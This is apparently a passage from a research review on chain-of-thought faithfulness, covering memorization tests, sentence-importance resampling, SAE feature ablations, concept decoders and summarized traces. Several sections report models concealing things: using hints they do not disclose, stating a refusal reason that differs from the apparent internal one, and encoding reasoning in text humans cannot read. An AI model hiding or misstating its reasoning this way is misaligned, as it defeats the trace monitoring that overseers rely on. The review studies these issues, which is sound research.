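Memory accounts for part of a model's ability to answer without a trace. Liu and colleagues took the questions that a model could solve without a trace in at least one of ten attempts and changed one number in each, so that the answer should change. The 7B model still gave the old answer to 31% of the English questions. About 10% of the edits had failed to change the answer, so recall probably explains less than 31%. When Liu and colleagues reworded the questions but kept the meaning, the model still solved 70% without a trace, so it had not simply memorized the wording.

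A fourth model, Nemotron-32B, which NVIDIA trained with reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its steps and then kept reasoning. Most chunks of such a trace come after the answer, so they cannot have produced it.

Liu and colleagues also tracked how highly each layer of a model ranked the first token of the correct answer. The ranking changed from layer to layer in much the same way in every language. Differences between the concepts for, say, German and Chinese may therefore reflect how models write in those languages more than how they compute. But this measure is coarse, and the models' internal activations in Swahili and Telugu resembled those in English less than the German or Chinese activations did.

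### Near-zero effects on easy English problems

Ki and colleagues designed 16 features by hand, three of which compare other languages with English. None of the other 13 had much effect on accuracy for English school problems, although many did in other languages and on AIME. Citing Liu and colleagues, the researchers suggest that models often compute the answers to these easy problems internally and use the trace mainly to present them.

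A simpler explanation is that the models made almost no mistakes. The two Qwen3 models in the published table got only three and four of the 250 English questions wrong. With so few mistakes, even a strong relationship between a feature and correctness produces a tiny effect. The study measures this effect as the change in predicted accuracy over two standard deviations of a feature. The table below shows how that measure would vary with overall accuracy if the strength of the relationship were fixed ($\beta = 0.5$ in the logistic regression).

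| Model and language | Accuracy | Change in predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, English | 98.8% | 1.2 points |
| Qwen3, German | 96.8% | 3.2 points |
| Distill-Qwen 7B, German | 76.4% | 18.0 points |
| Qwen3, Swahili | 37.2% | 23.0 points |

A relationship that looks important in the smaller model's German traces would barely show up in Qwen3's English ones. Three wrong answers are also too few to estimate $\beta$ itself.

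Latent reasoning alone would not necessarily produce near-zero effects. A model that computes its answers internally could still write "wait" whenever its confidence is low, and the word would then predict mistakes. To tell whether latent reasoning or high accuracy explains the near-zero effects, researchers could compare $\beta$ in models that make more mistakes in English. If $\beta$ were close to zero there too, high accuracy could not be the reason.

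Ki and colleagues measure V-information, which compares the log-probability of the correct answer with and without the trace. It should be close to zero if the trace only presents an answer the model already has, and positive if the model needs the trace. But many of the published averages for school problems are negative. One Qwen3 model averages −4.25 in German, which would mean that the trace makes the correct answer about 70 times less likely, yet that model solved 96.8% of the problems. The cause may be formatting, because the model usually writes out a solution after the trace before it states the number, so the number is unlikely to come immediately after the trace. These values can't be used to tell whether the model relied on its trace.

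### Written steps on harder problems

On AIME, no model in the study by Liu and colleagues had a latent reasoning score above 0.06 in any language. The models could rarely answer before the solution appeared in the text, so the written steps seem to be necessary on hard problems. This is the best argument for studying traces, and most of the multilingual study's features had their largest effects on these problems.

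Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the sentences that make the most difference. They chose ten competition problems that the 14-billion-parameter Distill-Qwen model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, then compared the answers:

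$$\mathrm{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of final answers when the model continues after sentence $S$. The other distribution comes from runs that start before $S$, but only those whose next sentence, $T$, differs in meaning from $S$, because a run that nearly repeats $S$ reveals little about what $S$ contributed. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero if they are identical.

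Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt were more important than calculations. But when Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and demanded an answer, calculations changed the answer most. A calculation can supply a number the answer needs and still have little importance, because the model would have carried it out anyway after choosing a plan.

In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, the answer the model first pursued. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the answer is 19. A sentence that makes the model reconsider the leading digit can change its answer, unlike one that repeats the multiplication of 5 by 4.

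Ki and colleagues adapted their eight labels for steps from this study, and in their data a larger share of uncertainty management usually went with lower accuracy. The two findings are compatible because importance measures how much a sentence changes the answers, for better or worse, whereas the label's share counts every expression of doubt equally. Dozens of doubts may mean that the model is stuck, even though a single well-placed one can lead it to correct a failing solution.

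A text-level autoencoder could easily miss a decisive sentence. The traces averaged 4,208 tokens, with about 29 tokens per sentence, so one embedding of a 400-word chunk would represent roughly 18 sentences. Resampling could complement the autoencoder. A researcher could take chunks that fit a concept, have the model continue from just before each one, and compare the runs in which the concept reappears with those in which it does not. This requires a model that can continue a partial trace, but not access to its activations.

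The resampling results come from only 20 traces, all for problems of medium difficulty. Estimates based on the model's internal attention had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with them. The resampling results show that written sentences influence the answer, but not that a sentence does so for the reason a reader would assume. "Wait, check the leading digit" might help because it mentions the digit, or because "Wait" starts a new attempt. Young also cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning steps in text in a way that human readers cannot interpret.

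### Comparing the computation with and without a trace

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the effect of chain-of-thought prompting inside two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They presented grade-school problems either alone or after three examples with detailed solutions. They then copied SAE features from the run with examples into the run without them and measured how the log-probability of the correct answer changed. Copying 20 features usually raised that probability in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one.

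In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many features. They also trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so another possible explanation is that features with the same number in the two autoencoders don't represent the same thing.

The experiment also shows little about written reasoning, because the activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It therefore measures the effect of the worked examples, not of a trace. Two models are also too few to establish at what size the effect begins. The original abstract describes "a clear scale threshold", but the version Chen and colleagues published in March 2026 describes a contrast between the two sizes instead.

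Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, avoid the first two problems. They used one autoencoder for both runs and had the model write a full trace in one of them. Their September 2026 study covers five models, including Qwen3-8B, and four datasets. They recorded the activations at the point where the model gives its answer, once after a trace and once without any, and found the SAE features that were active both times. They then removed these shared features from the run without a trace and measured

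$$\Delta p = P(\hat y\mid r)-P(\hat y\mid r')$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's answer, $r$ is the original activations and $r'$ is the same activations without the shared features. If the probability of the answer falls from 0.8 to 0.3, $\Delta p$ is 0.5.

Removing the shared features lowered the probability considerably, while removing the same number of other active features hardly changed it. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect. Examples with above-median similarity between the two runs had an above-median $\Delta p$ 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A correlation between two sets of features is therefore weak evidence about what produces the answer, even inside the model.

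Wang and colleagues also found that some influential features had no counterpart in the trace. In one question about Chinese folk art, a shared feature responded to exam-style text that seemed to be translated from Chinese. There would be no reason to mention this in a trace. Conversely, some of what the model wrote did not appear among its most active features.

The study treats a high $\Delta p$ as evidence of faithfulness, but it could have another cause. Suppose a model works out the answer internally, writes a trace that plays no part in it, and then gives that answer. The same features would produce the answer with or without the trace, and removing them would have a large effect. The study also includes only examples where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. This excludes problems that the model can solve only with the trace, where its written steps matter most.

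Another way to find what a trace omits is to train a second model to interpret the activations. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) does this for Llama 3.1 8B. An encoder reduces the activations at each token to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A second language model, the decoder, then answers questions about the original model using only those concepts. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

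Huang and colleagues report that the decoder revealed that the model had used secret hints, which the model did not disclose when asked. When the model refused a harmful request, its stated reason was typically the user's safety, while the decoder's explanation was legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active. Huang and colleagues describe such uses of the decoder as speculative. An active concept may not have caused the refusal, so the decoder's explanation would still need a test such as steering. Circuit-based Reasoning Verification goes further by tracing how features influence one another, but it also needs the model's weights.

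### Raw traces and summaries

For closed models, outside researchers have only the text, and often not all of it. When OpenAI released its closed model o1 in 2024, it withheld the raw traces and showed users a summary instead. In 2025, Anthropic introduced summaries with Claude 4, after showing the full traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google began providing summaries for Gemini 2.5. The 12 models in Young's experiments all output their raw reasoning. They come from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Baidu, the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA, StepFun, ByteDance and OpenAI (the open-weight gpt-oss-120b).

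A trace's text can be useful even if it doesn't reflect the model's computation. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that traces can help people monitor a model as long as the traces correlate with the behavior of interest. A text-level autoencoder also needs only a correlation to predict correctness. If a concept reliably accompanies wrong answers, people can use it to flag traces for checking.

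A model's visible answer omits much of what is in its trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer. In 32.4% they appeared in both, in 11.8% in neither, and in 0.5% only in the answer. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 answers contained such words, although 93% of its traces did.

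The true gap may be smaller. The keywords include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which a long trace can easily contain for other reasons. Young also tested visible answers rather than developers' summaries, and the summaries may keep more of the reasoning.

A summary would still change what the autoencoder learns. If another model writes it, the embedding reflects that model's vocabulary and style as well as the content of the trace. The German trace repeats itself, but a good summary would state the point once. A summary of a Thai trace that mixes languages might be entirely in Thai. The summarizer might also correct a mistake or leave out a failed attempt. The correctness label would stay the same, so some concepts could still predict it, but they would describe the summaries rather than the traces.

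Ki and colleagues could measure this with their existing data by having a language model summarize the traces and running the procedure on both the originals and the summaries. In the summaries, the procedure would probably still find concepts about mathematical content, such as the one about logarithms, but not those about repetition, language mixing and the word "Wait", which make up much of what the autoencoders added to the hand-designed features.
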